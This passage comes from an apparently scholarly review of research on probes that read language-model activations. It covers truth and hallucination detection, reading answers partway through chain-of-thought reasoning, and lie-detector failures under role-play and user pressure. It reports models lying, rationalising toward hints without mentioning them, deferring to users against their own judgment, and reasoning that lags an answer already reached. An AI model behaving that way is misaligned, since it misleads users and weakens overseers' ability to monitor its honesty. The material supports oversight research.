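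There is also some evidence that models represent the same property differently in their own text. G. and Lindsey found directions that track how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the model is about the next one. In one chat model, they compared the directions found in conversations containing its own replies with those found in conversations containing a small Qwen model's replies. The two sets of directions were almost at right angles, even though the conversations had the same format.

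If truth directions changed this much, a probe trained on given text would fail on the model's own assertions. The probes from Azaria and Mitchell and from Bao and colleagues still did better than chance on models' own answers, so truth directions probably changed less in those models. But those models had at most 8 billion parameters. G. and Lindsey found that chat models with about 2 billion parameters were no more certain when reading their own text than when reading another model's. Models with about 70 billion parameters were more certain on their own text, with entropy 0.1 to 0.4 lower. Tests on small models might therefore miss a problem that appears in larger ones.

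### Training on another model's mistakes

Which model wrote the training text seems to matter little for detecting false claims. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented or incorrect names, dates, citations and similar details. They asked five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for long, detailed answers about subjects such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then used web search to check each detail.

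The probes score every token and flag a detail based on the highest score within it. Obeso and colleagues tried plain linear probes and probes with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's own layers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA probe 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best measure based on the model's uncertainty. These main probes were trained on about 25,000 answers by all five models, so most of the training text came from models other than the one being tested.

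In two further tests, Obeso and colleagues trained or tested one model's probe on answers written by another model. First, they trained a LoRA probe for each model on its own answers, then tested it on answers by the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. Second, they trained a probe for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

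When a probe on Llama is used to check Mistral's answer, it has access only to Llama's internal response to the text, such as whether Llama recognises a court case, and not to what was happening inside Mistral. This fits another of their results, that probes on larger models were better at checking every model's answers. All the probes were also better at checking smaller models' answers, perhaps because larger models mention true facts that the checking model hasn't learned.

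The type of text mattered more than its author. On long answers, linear probes trained on short quiz answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, even though the same model wrote both sets. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiments, planted errors were also a poor substitute for real ones in training. Real errors by another model may be better training data than artificial errors in text that closely resembles the model's own.

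However, these results don't show that ordinary statement probes will transfer. The first cross-model test used LoRA probes, which change the activations as well as reading them, and all the training text came from language models. The labels were also imperfect. In a check with known errors, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It labelled details it couldn't verify as hallucinations, so a probe could score higher by flagging obscure but accurate details, whichever model had written them.

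A model's activations contain a little information about its own mistakes that another model's activations lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same questions and trained probes to predict whether one of them would answer correctly. Probes reading another model's activations did about as well as probes reading the answering model's own. This is partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

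Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On two factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the answering model's own activations gave an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the other model's, averaged over layers. They gave no consistent advantage in mathematics. The small factual advantage reflects what the model can recall before it answers, not whether it recognises its own text.

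The wording of an answer can sometimes reveal whether it is correct, without any activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on answers that models had generated. The paper therefore also tested a task where the wording could not help, in which a model had to judge whether an ant moving around a grid would end at a stated position. A classifier that saw only the stated position scored 0.50, the same as guessing. A probe scored 0.70 for short paths, which the model could partly follow, but only 0.58 for long ones. The model could thus evaluate a claim that someone else had supplied, as long as it could work out the answer.

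### Which labels depend on the author?

Suppose the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" appears in a model's turn. The model may have written it to mislead a user, or a researcher may have inserted it into an ordinary conversation. Either way, the sentence is wrong, and the model can compare it with what it has learned about Australia. Who wrote the sentence should therefore matter little to a probe trained to detect wrong claims, provided that the training and test texts are of the same type and contain similar errors.

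The label "did the speaker intend this?" differs between the two cases. In the first, the model planned to state the falsehood. In the second, it had probably prepared to output "Canberra", which conflicts with the inserted word. If a researcher labels the second case as deception, the probe may learn to detect unexpected text. It could then miss a lie that the model planned and wrote fluently.

A lie involves a claim that the model represents as false and a decision to assert it. Text the model didn't write can supply examples of false claims, but it is a doubtful source of examples of the decision. So researchers have compared lie detectors trained on a model's own lies with detectors trained on other text.

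One simple check is to run the probe on two sets of true statements in the model's turn, matched for topic, length and format, where the model wrote only one set. A truth probe should give both sets similar scores. If it gives lower scores to the statements the model didn't write, it is responding partly to authorship, and its low scores for prefilled lies are weak evidence that it can detect lies the model writes itself.

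## What can a probe read while the model is reasoning?

To study a chain of thought, researchers usually train a new probe on the model's own reasoning, with the model's final answer as the label. Such a probe might predict that the model will choose option B, but it doesn't assess whether any particular sentence is true. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the model's final answer. That success doesn't show that a statement probe would transfer to reasoning.

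No published study appears to have trained a probe on given statements, frozen it and used it to score the steps of a model's reasoning. Two studies come close. One, *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), trains probes on individual steps of solutions to school maths problems. The correct steps come from reference solutions, and another language model wrote the incorrect ones. The best probes, which read single attention heads (parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens), classified up to 85% of steps correctly. But they learned from reasoning steps rather than isolated statements, and the steps were all given text.

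*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses reasoning that the model wrote. It splits the text at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", has another model check the intermediate answer in each part, and trains a small neural network as a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. This covers claims the model makes before reaching its conclusion, but the probe was again trained on such claims.

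### Sentences the model does not assert

A statement probe applied to a chain of thought would also read many sentences that aren't claims. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats supposing something as a distinct attitude from believing it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in models' reasoning by function and separates self-checks and expressions of doubt from hypotheses, assumptions and calculations.

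In the invented trace below, a user has asked whether a friend is right that 91 is a prime number.

| Sentence in the reasoning | Function | True? | Does the model assert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend says that 91 is prime. | quotation | yes, but the quoted claim is false | only that the friend says it |
| Suppose that 91 is prime. | hypothesis | the supposed claim is false | no |
| Then 7 does not divide it. | step to be refuted | no | only under the hypothesis |
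| Let me check: 7 × 12 is 91. | calculation | no | yes, until the next line |
| Wait, 7 × 12 is 84, but 7 × 13 is 91. | correction | yes | yes |
| So 91 is not prime. | conclusion | yes | yes |

If the model believes that 7 divides 91, a good belief probe should give the third sentence a low score. A monitor that treated low scores as signs of dishonesty would flag an honest proof by contradiction. The model asserts only one falsehood, in the fourth sentence. A low score there would suggest that its activations reflected the error before the text corrected it, and a high score would suggest that it briefly believed the wrong product. Researchers sometimes use a chain of thought as evidence that a model is lying, but a false sentence in it is not enough to show this.

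The hypothesis may also change the score of the sentence after it, as premises did in experiments by Schouten and colleagues. For example, "Suppose that 91 is prime" might raise the score of "Then 7 does not divide it". A researcher could check by replacing that second sentence with "Then 7 divides it", which is true but contradicts the hypothesis. The replacement should score higher than the original if the probe tracks what the model believes about 91, and lower if it tracks what follows from the hypothesis.

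### An answer before the reasoning ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, set aside the truth of individual sentences. At each point in the reasoning, they asked which of four options the model would eventually choose. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They compared three methods:

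- *An attention probe* combines the activations of all the tokens so far and predicts the final choice.
- *A forced answer* cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer at once, and reads the probability it gives to each option.
- *A text monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the option the model seems to favour, or none if the text doesn't show a preference.

In its basic form, an attention probe gives option $c$ the following score after $t$ tokens:

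$$s_c=\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_i\,(v_c\cdot h_i),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{q\cdot h_j}}$$

The probe learns a vector $q$, which determines how much weight $a_i$ each token gets, and a vector $v_c$ for each option, which determines what a token contributes to that option's score. Boppana and colleagues trained it on randomly shortened stretches of reasoning so that it would work at any point in the reasoning.

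The attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe reading one token reached 32%, barely above guessing. Without retraining, the attention probe reached 68% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. They measure this by the difference between the rates at which two methods' accuracy changes as the reasoning proceeds.

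| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of question, since most MMLU questions need only recall and GPQA questions need several steps of reasoning. This explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 very well but GPT-OSS less well, because GPT-OSS's difference on hard questions is still more than half its difference on easy ones.

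In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about the term "New World Order". The probe gives one option a probability above 90% from the first step, but the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times.

This need not be a performance, since a person who thinks of an answer immediately may also check it before replying. The monitor was bound to lag behind because it was instructed not to solve the question and to wait for signs of a preference. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, not that the model was hiding it. Some early answers may also be memorised. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) raises this concern about MATH, a public benchmark older than the models tested on it, and the same could apply to MMLU.

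The probe was less accurate at predicting smaller models' answers. Boppana and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and the probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose with model size from 55% to 73%. Probes trained on other labels can do well on small models too. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains attention-based probes on labels derived from forced answers, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.92 and 0.99 on maths, coding, tool use and exam questions, though each probe was tested on the kind of question it had been trained on.

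### Backtracking and stopping early

Sometimes the probe's prediction changes along with the model's text. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned as if the question were about Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

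To see how typical this is, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

In *Reasoning Theater*, reconsiderations did not consistently follow large shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues varied the number of steps or the size of shift they counted. The abstract says that reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts,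 but a twofold difference is much weaker than that. Difficulty could also explain the difference, because a hard question may cause both low confidence and more second thoughts.

A model can also write "wait" without then changing its answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built nine tests for methods of analysing reasoning, describe a maths problem on which Qwen3-32B checked its answer 13 times and never changed it. In one of their tests, probes predicted whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 even when they had been trained on other kinds of question, while GPT-5.2, given only the text, did worse than chance.

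If the answer is available early, a system can save computation by stopping the model's reasoning once the probe is confident enough and using the probe's answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, Boppana and colleagues found that a 95% confidence threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% and also kept 97%. The paper's abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company where most of the team works, uses the 68% figure.

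This only works if the probe's confidence is reliable on new questions. For GPT-OSS, the probe trained on MMLU was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Ivanova and colleagues trained probes to estimate Qwen3-32B's uncertainty partway through its reasoning, measured as the entropy of its answers when forced to respond at that point. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation in entropy on the kind of question used in training, but on four other datasets it typically did worse than always guessing the average.

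### Why one token may not be enough

Statement probes usually read a single token, so the linear probe's 32% is discouraging. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar failure. It trained linear probes on single tokens from Gemma 3 27B's reasoning to predict the correct answers to 500 two-option questions. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's accuracy only in the last ten.

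But Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, predicted the answers of five small models from a single token before any reasoning. They used the difference-of-means method on the last token of the prompt. Each of their four tasks had its own probe:

| Task | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence about history contain an anachronism? | 0.988 | 1.000 |
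| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 | 0.878 |

The probes did worst on logic, where the models benefited most from reasoning.

The choice of label probably explains much of the difference from the other two experiments. Cox and colleagues shuffled the options and trained each probe on the meaning of the answer, such as "implausible", not on its letter. A model may well represent implausibility the same way across many sentences about sport. But "option B" means something different in every question, and the model may record that it is the answer at only a few tokens. An attention probe can find those tokens, while a single-token probe will usually miss them.

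Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was reasoning. This changed answers more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length. Sometimes the model generated a false premise that supported its new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and sometimes its premises stayed true but its conclusion didn't follow from them. The researchers added the vector at the answer tokens too, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards one answer. In a reasoning model, the same method rarely changed the answer.

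The answer that a probe reads in advance may still change as the model reasons. On the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect, Cox and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with flawed reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. Every model then changed its answer more than half the time.

### Reasoning towards a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether a probe can detect that a hint has changed a model's answer when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, both without a hint and with hints pointing to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer prefilled in the model's turn, or a tag in the prompt that marked the "correct" choice.

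Suppose a model chooses A without a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin label its response "motivated" if it switches to B when the hint says B, "resistant" if it stays with A despite that hint, and "aligned" if it chooses A when the hint also says A. Motivated and aligned responses both agree with the hint, so telling them apart requires knowing the model's answer without it. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin left out responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert".

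Their main probes are non-linear and usually outperformed linear ones. A probe on activations from before the reasoning began separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of the reasoning. Its AUROC for separating motivated responses from all others was between 0.65 and 0.82. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning outperformed GPT-5 nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

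Another set of probes was trained to predict which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's opinion as the hint, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. In the middle, the current token's activation didn't contain the hinted option, but the model could still attend to the hint's own tokens.

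These probes may be detecting something other than the hint's influence, such as whether the answer is correct. Most hints point to wrong options, so a model that usually answers correctly will tend to be wrong when motivated and right when aligned. Ivanova and colleagues had this problem in a similar test. When they allowed wrong hints, text monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right, so the researchers switched to using only correct hints. In their test of whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, a measure of the model's indecision had an AUROC of 0.83 by itself.

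A motivated response may also be sincere, because an expert's opinion is evidence that an unsure model may accept. The label shows only that the hint changed the answer, so the model may not have believed a different one.

### How much comes from nearby words?

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) suggests that much of the benefit of finished reasoning comes from its words and short phrases, not from the order of its argument. Their "probe" is a language model that answers a question after reading fixed reasoning, so the experiment resembles forced answering more than reading activations with a classifier. Wang and Wei scrambled the reasoning in various ways and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table shows results for one of their eight pairings of a model that writes the reasoning with a model that answers.

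| Reasoning supplied | MMLU-Pro | Hard maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Random words provided 57% of the total gain on MMLU-Pro and 41% on the maths problems. With three-word blocks, these shares rose to 83% and 75%. Removing sentences that announced the answer made little difference on the multiple-choice tests, so the model was not just copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages on the same topic provided almost no benefit. The result applies only to reading existing reasoning, because a model may still need to work through the steps to produce those words.

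Local clues in the reasoning text don't explain the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. On MMLU, the attention probe and the forced answers were already accurate when there was almost no reasoning to read, so the information must have come from the question and what the model had learned. Local clues are a more serious problem for the hard questions, where accuracy grew as the reasoning got longer. Boppana and colleagues interpret that growth as genuine reasoning, but the attention probe combines information from many tokens and could be adding up local clues.

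Their control doesn't rule this out. They trained an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance, which shows that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising its training examples. But clues in the wording would be related to the real labels and not to random ones. A classifier trained only on the words would be a better comparison. Ivanova and colleagues included one in their tests, and it was often competitive with probes.

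Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a clearer advantage for activations on a different task, identifying which steps a model needs to solve a maths problem correctly. Their probes classified at least 80% of steps correctly, better than classifiers based on word frequencies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% by reading the text. When the model processed each step without the preceding text, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. So, at least for this label, a step's activations contain information beyond the step's own words.

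Neither Boppana and colleagues nor Wang and Wei ran an attention probe on scrambled reasoning. If such a probe's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond still rose as it was given more of the scrambled text, the rise would be poor evidence that the model was following an argument. If the rise disappeared, the probe would have to depend on the order of the text, but it could still be reading the conclusions of individual steps without tracking whether the model believed them.

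## What does it read when the model plays a role or is talked round?

If a probe's score for a claim changes when a model plays Charles Darwin, or when a user talks the model out of a correct answer, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *Changed belief*: the model now treats the claim as true and would rely on it outside the role.
- *Changed speaker*: the activations reflect what the character holds true. The model still treats the claim as false, and the old score would return if the role ended.
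- *Broken probe*: the new context changed something else that the probe responds to, such as how likely the text is, so the score no longer measures what anyone holds true.

### Historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false claims that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all the claims are false, any difference in how the two sets' scores change is more likely to come from the character than from the truth of the claims.

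The experiment used five methods to change the model:

- *A system prompt* describes the character's period, manner and knowledge.
- *Examples in the prompt* give up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- *Persona fine-tuning* trains the model on 300 answers written in character.
- *Character training* teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in character.
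- *Misalignment training* involves no historical character. Training on bad medical advice makes the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

With the system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B said it was the character every time, and after persona fine-tuning it did so 98% of the time. Small changes in the probe's scores therefore can't be due to the model failing to play the part.

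The table shows the results for the three kinds of training, on the scale from 0 (the average false sentence) to 1 (the average true one). To test the model's commitment, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a false claim into its turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
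|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Misalignment training | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. Outdated theories seem to score well above blunt falsehoods even without role-play. The fine-tuned model often withdrew the character's false beliefs while staying in character. It defended 65% of the claims that were true both then and now, but only 0.5% of the false claims that the character would have rejected. The scores were weakly related to whether the model defended a claim. It defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

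The three shifts are not directly comparable. The character-training figure is relative to claims the character would have rejected, and it was measured at layer 30, where the plain-text probe fails on chat-formatted sentences. At layer 56, where the plain-text probe works, a probe retrained on the character-trained model gave a shift of +0.201. The original probe gave only +0.04, but its direction gave +0.39 when Sturgeon and colleagues reset the 0 and 1 of the scale for the new model. All these estimates are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest.

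The +0.28 comes from a different set of claims, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. In the same model, scores for false claims about ordinary facts moved by only 0.01, yet the model often defended those claims too. The change the probe detected therefore can't fully explain why the model defends false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also compared misalignment training with the same amount of training as Ada Lovelace. Scores shifted by +0.44 after misalignment training and +0.17 after Lovelace training, but again each model was scored on its own kind of claim. A fairer comparison would score both models on both kinds.

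The effect of examples in the prompt may also depend little on the particular character. In Llama, also at layer 30, facts about the character's life produced a gap of 0.88 between the accepted and rejected claims, in the probe's raw units. Facts about the other characters produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopedia facts a gap of 0.33. Much of the change may therefore come from a historical setting or a longer prompt. In a smaller Qwen model, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

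A more basic limitation is that none of these scores is for a statement the model wrote in character. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's turn, so the probe measured how a model playing Darwin processes someone else's remark about the aether. The model might represent its own assertion differently. They report similar results with the statements in the model's turn, but the model hadn't chosen to write those sentences. It also hadn't chosen the claims it had to defend, so when it backed down, it may have been abandoning claims it would never have made.

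### A conversation that reverses the scores

Lampinen and colleagues read activations in the model's turn and found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, prefilled each possible answer in turn, and applied a probe at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the scores $\phi$ as

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other one. A negative margin means that the false answers score higher overall.

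Lampinen and colleagues' simplest test told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, after which the margin became negative. The probe may have learned which answer the context called for, since in ordinary conversations that is the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labelled by which answers were actually true. The margin still became negative after the replayed conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras, and after one about the model's consciousness, but only on questions about those subjects.

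The model's answers changed as well. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, which treats the disputed claim that the model has no experiences as the factual answer.

Several variations of the experiment suggest that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs, as Lampinen and colleagues conclude. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticising its own replies, the margin recovered substantially, though not fully. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the scores. Gemma's own conversation about consciousness had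 much the same effect as one written with another model, so the change didn't depend on Gemma having written the replies.

But the probe may also have stopped measuring the same thing. In a related experiment, the researchers pushed activations along a direction that made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often. This direction was different from the main probe's, and its effect did not reverse after the conversation about consciousness. Still, the result shows that a direction can affect the model's computation differently after a long conversation.

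These results seem to conflict with the small effects that Sturgeon and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in several ways. A system prompt that describes Darwin contains no argument for the aether, whereas the chakra conversation contained many replies in the model's turn supporting the claims that the probe later scored. One experiment placed the claims in the user's turn and the other in the model's. They also used different models and measured different things, since a false claim's score can rise slightly without exceeding a true claim's. A researcher could test which difference matters by having the model defend the aether over a long conversation and then scoring the same claim in each speaker's turn.

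### Giving way to a user

A user can change a model's answer without giving it a character to play. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 200 trivia questions. Tran trained a probe on the model's own first answers, labelled right or wrong, so it was not a statement probe. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's second answers, each given after one of four replies from the user.

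| User's reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in score where the answer stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | +0.38 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 | +0.38 |
| Objects and suggests a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | +0.27 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | +0.27 |

(Most of the 15 losses in the last row were errors in the automatic marking.)

The probe scored wrong answers higher after the user simply asked again, even when the model repeated its answer word for word. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

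This conclusion doesn't apply to every model. When Tran scored only questions that the probe had not seen in training, the scores of answers that stayed wrong still rose by 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B. The result also held, more weakly, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not for four other models. Some of the rise might be a general upward shift in the second turn. Right answers already scored close to 1 on the training questions, so a shift in every score would show up mainly in the wrong answers. Such a rise would reflect a fault in the probe and wouldn't show that the model had become more attached to its errors.

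Tran also measured the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its latest answer was true. When the model had replaced a right answer with a user's wrong suggestion, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. The model usually judged the suggestion false even after adopting it, which looks more like deference than a changed belief. The probe's score on these answers also fell, by 0.35, as it should if the probe tracks truth. The probe failed most clearly on the answers that stayed wrong.

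### False claims the character wrote

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on claims that models wrote in character, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not do. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered about 100 questions for each persona, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. The dataset keeps only questions where the assistant's answer was right and the character's answer clearly contradicted it.

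In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by distinguishing the prompts. In the second, both answers follow the persona's prompt. In three further tests, the false answer is, respectively, the more likely text, the answer a character privately believes, and the answer that follows an instruction. In the last test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama.

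| Probe's training data | Each answer's own prompt | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | False answer believed by character | False answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
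| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus true answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second row is the most relevant to transfer. A probe trained on given statements in chat format usually scored Llama's in-character falsehoods below its ordinary true answers, and using the same prompt for both hardly changed this. This supports the view that a persona prompt changes Llama's words more than what it treats as true, this time with false claims that the model wrote itself.

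The same probe did much worse on Gemma. When each answer followed its own prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.735 for Gemma 3 and 0.672 for Gemma 4. When the persona's prompt preceded both answers, the AUROC for Gemma 4 fell to 0.215, so false answers usually scored higher than true ones. On this test, the plain-text version of the probe reached 0.823 for Gemma 3, the model that Lampinen and colleagues studied. A one-line persona prompt therefore didn't reverse that version's scores as a long conversation had reversed those of their probe, although the questions and probes were different.

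In the test with a shared prompt, the model wrote the character's false answer after that prompt, while the true answer is a prefill that it probably wouldn't have written there. A probe that responds to unexpected text, or to text that breaks an instruction, could therefore score the true answer lower than the false one. The last column shows how strong the preference for obedient text can be. Of the earlier probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested, all but one usually scored "[11]" above "(13)". The exception also scored most in-character falsehoods above true answers.

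The probe in the last row was designed to avoid this problem. Some of its training examples instruct the model to answer "No" whatever the question and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers appear in the training data, with "Yes" labelled true. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because its training data targeted such cues, but it also did best on Llama's in-character claims. Information about which answer was true must still have been in the activations, so many of the other probes' failures don't show that the model's beliefs had changed. The new probe did worst on the wizard and on a citizen from *Star Trek*, with AUROCs of about 0.89 after the persona's prompt. The paper suggests that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

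### Is a false claim in character a lie?

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts a character's false claim as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, because a user who reads the claim is misinformed whatever the model's motive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead label a falsehood honest if the model tells it openly as part of a role or game, and they count it as a false positive when a probe flags it.

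Two deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting a line as an actor. Both flagged fewer than 36% when the model was paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line, or speaking as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%.

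Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive. The tests with sarcasm and recital support this well. The alien test is less informative. In the example they print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so a low alarm rate may only mean that many of the alien's statements were true.

A probe that gave low scores to falsehoods told in a game would be correct if it were meant to detect whether the model treats the words as true, but wrong if it were meant to detect whether the model is trying to mislead someone. No single threshold can fit both papers' definitions, because a medieval physician's claim that bleeding cures fever would be a lie under one and honest under the other. A researcher therefore has to choose which question the probe should answer before counting its errors.

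### Telling the explanations apart

Since a changed score is ambiguous by itself, researchers need further tests. The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Changed belief | Changed speaker | Broken probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to leave the role, keeping the earlier text | Score and answers stay changed | Both return to normal | Score may stay wrong while answers are normal |
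| Attribute the claim to another speaker in the same conversation | Little change | Score depends on the speaker | No consistent pattern |
| Vary likelihood or obedience while keeping the claim's truth fixed | Little change | Little change | Score changes |
| Ask for decisions that depend on the claim, outside the role | Decisions follow the new claim | Decisions follow the old belief | Decisions are unrelated to the score |

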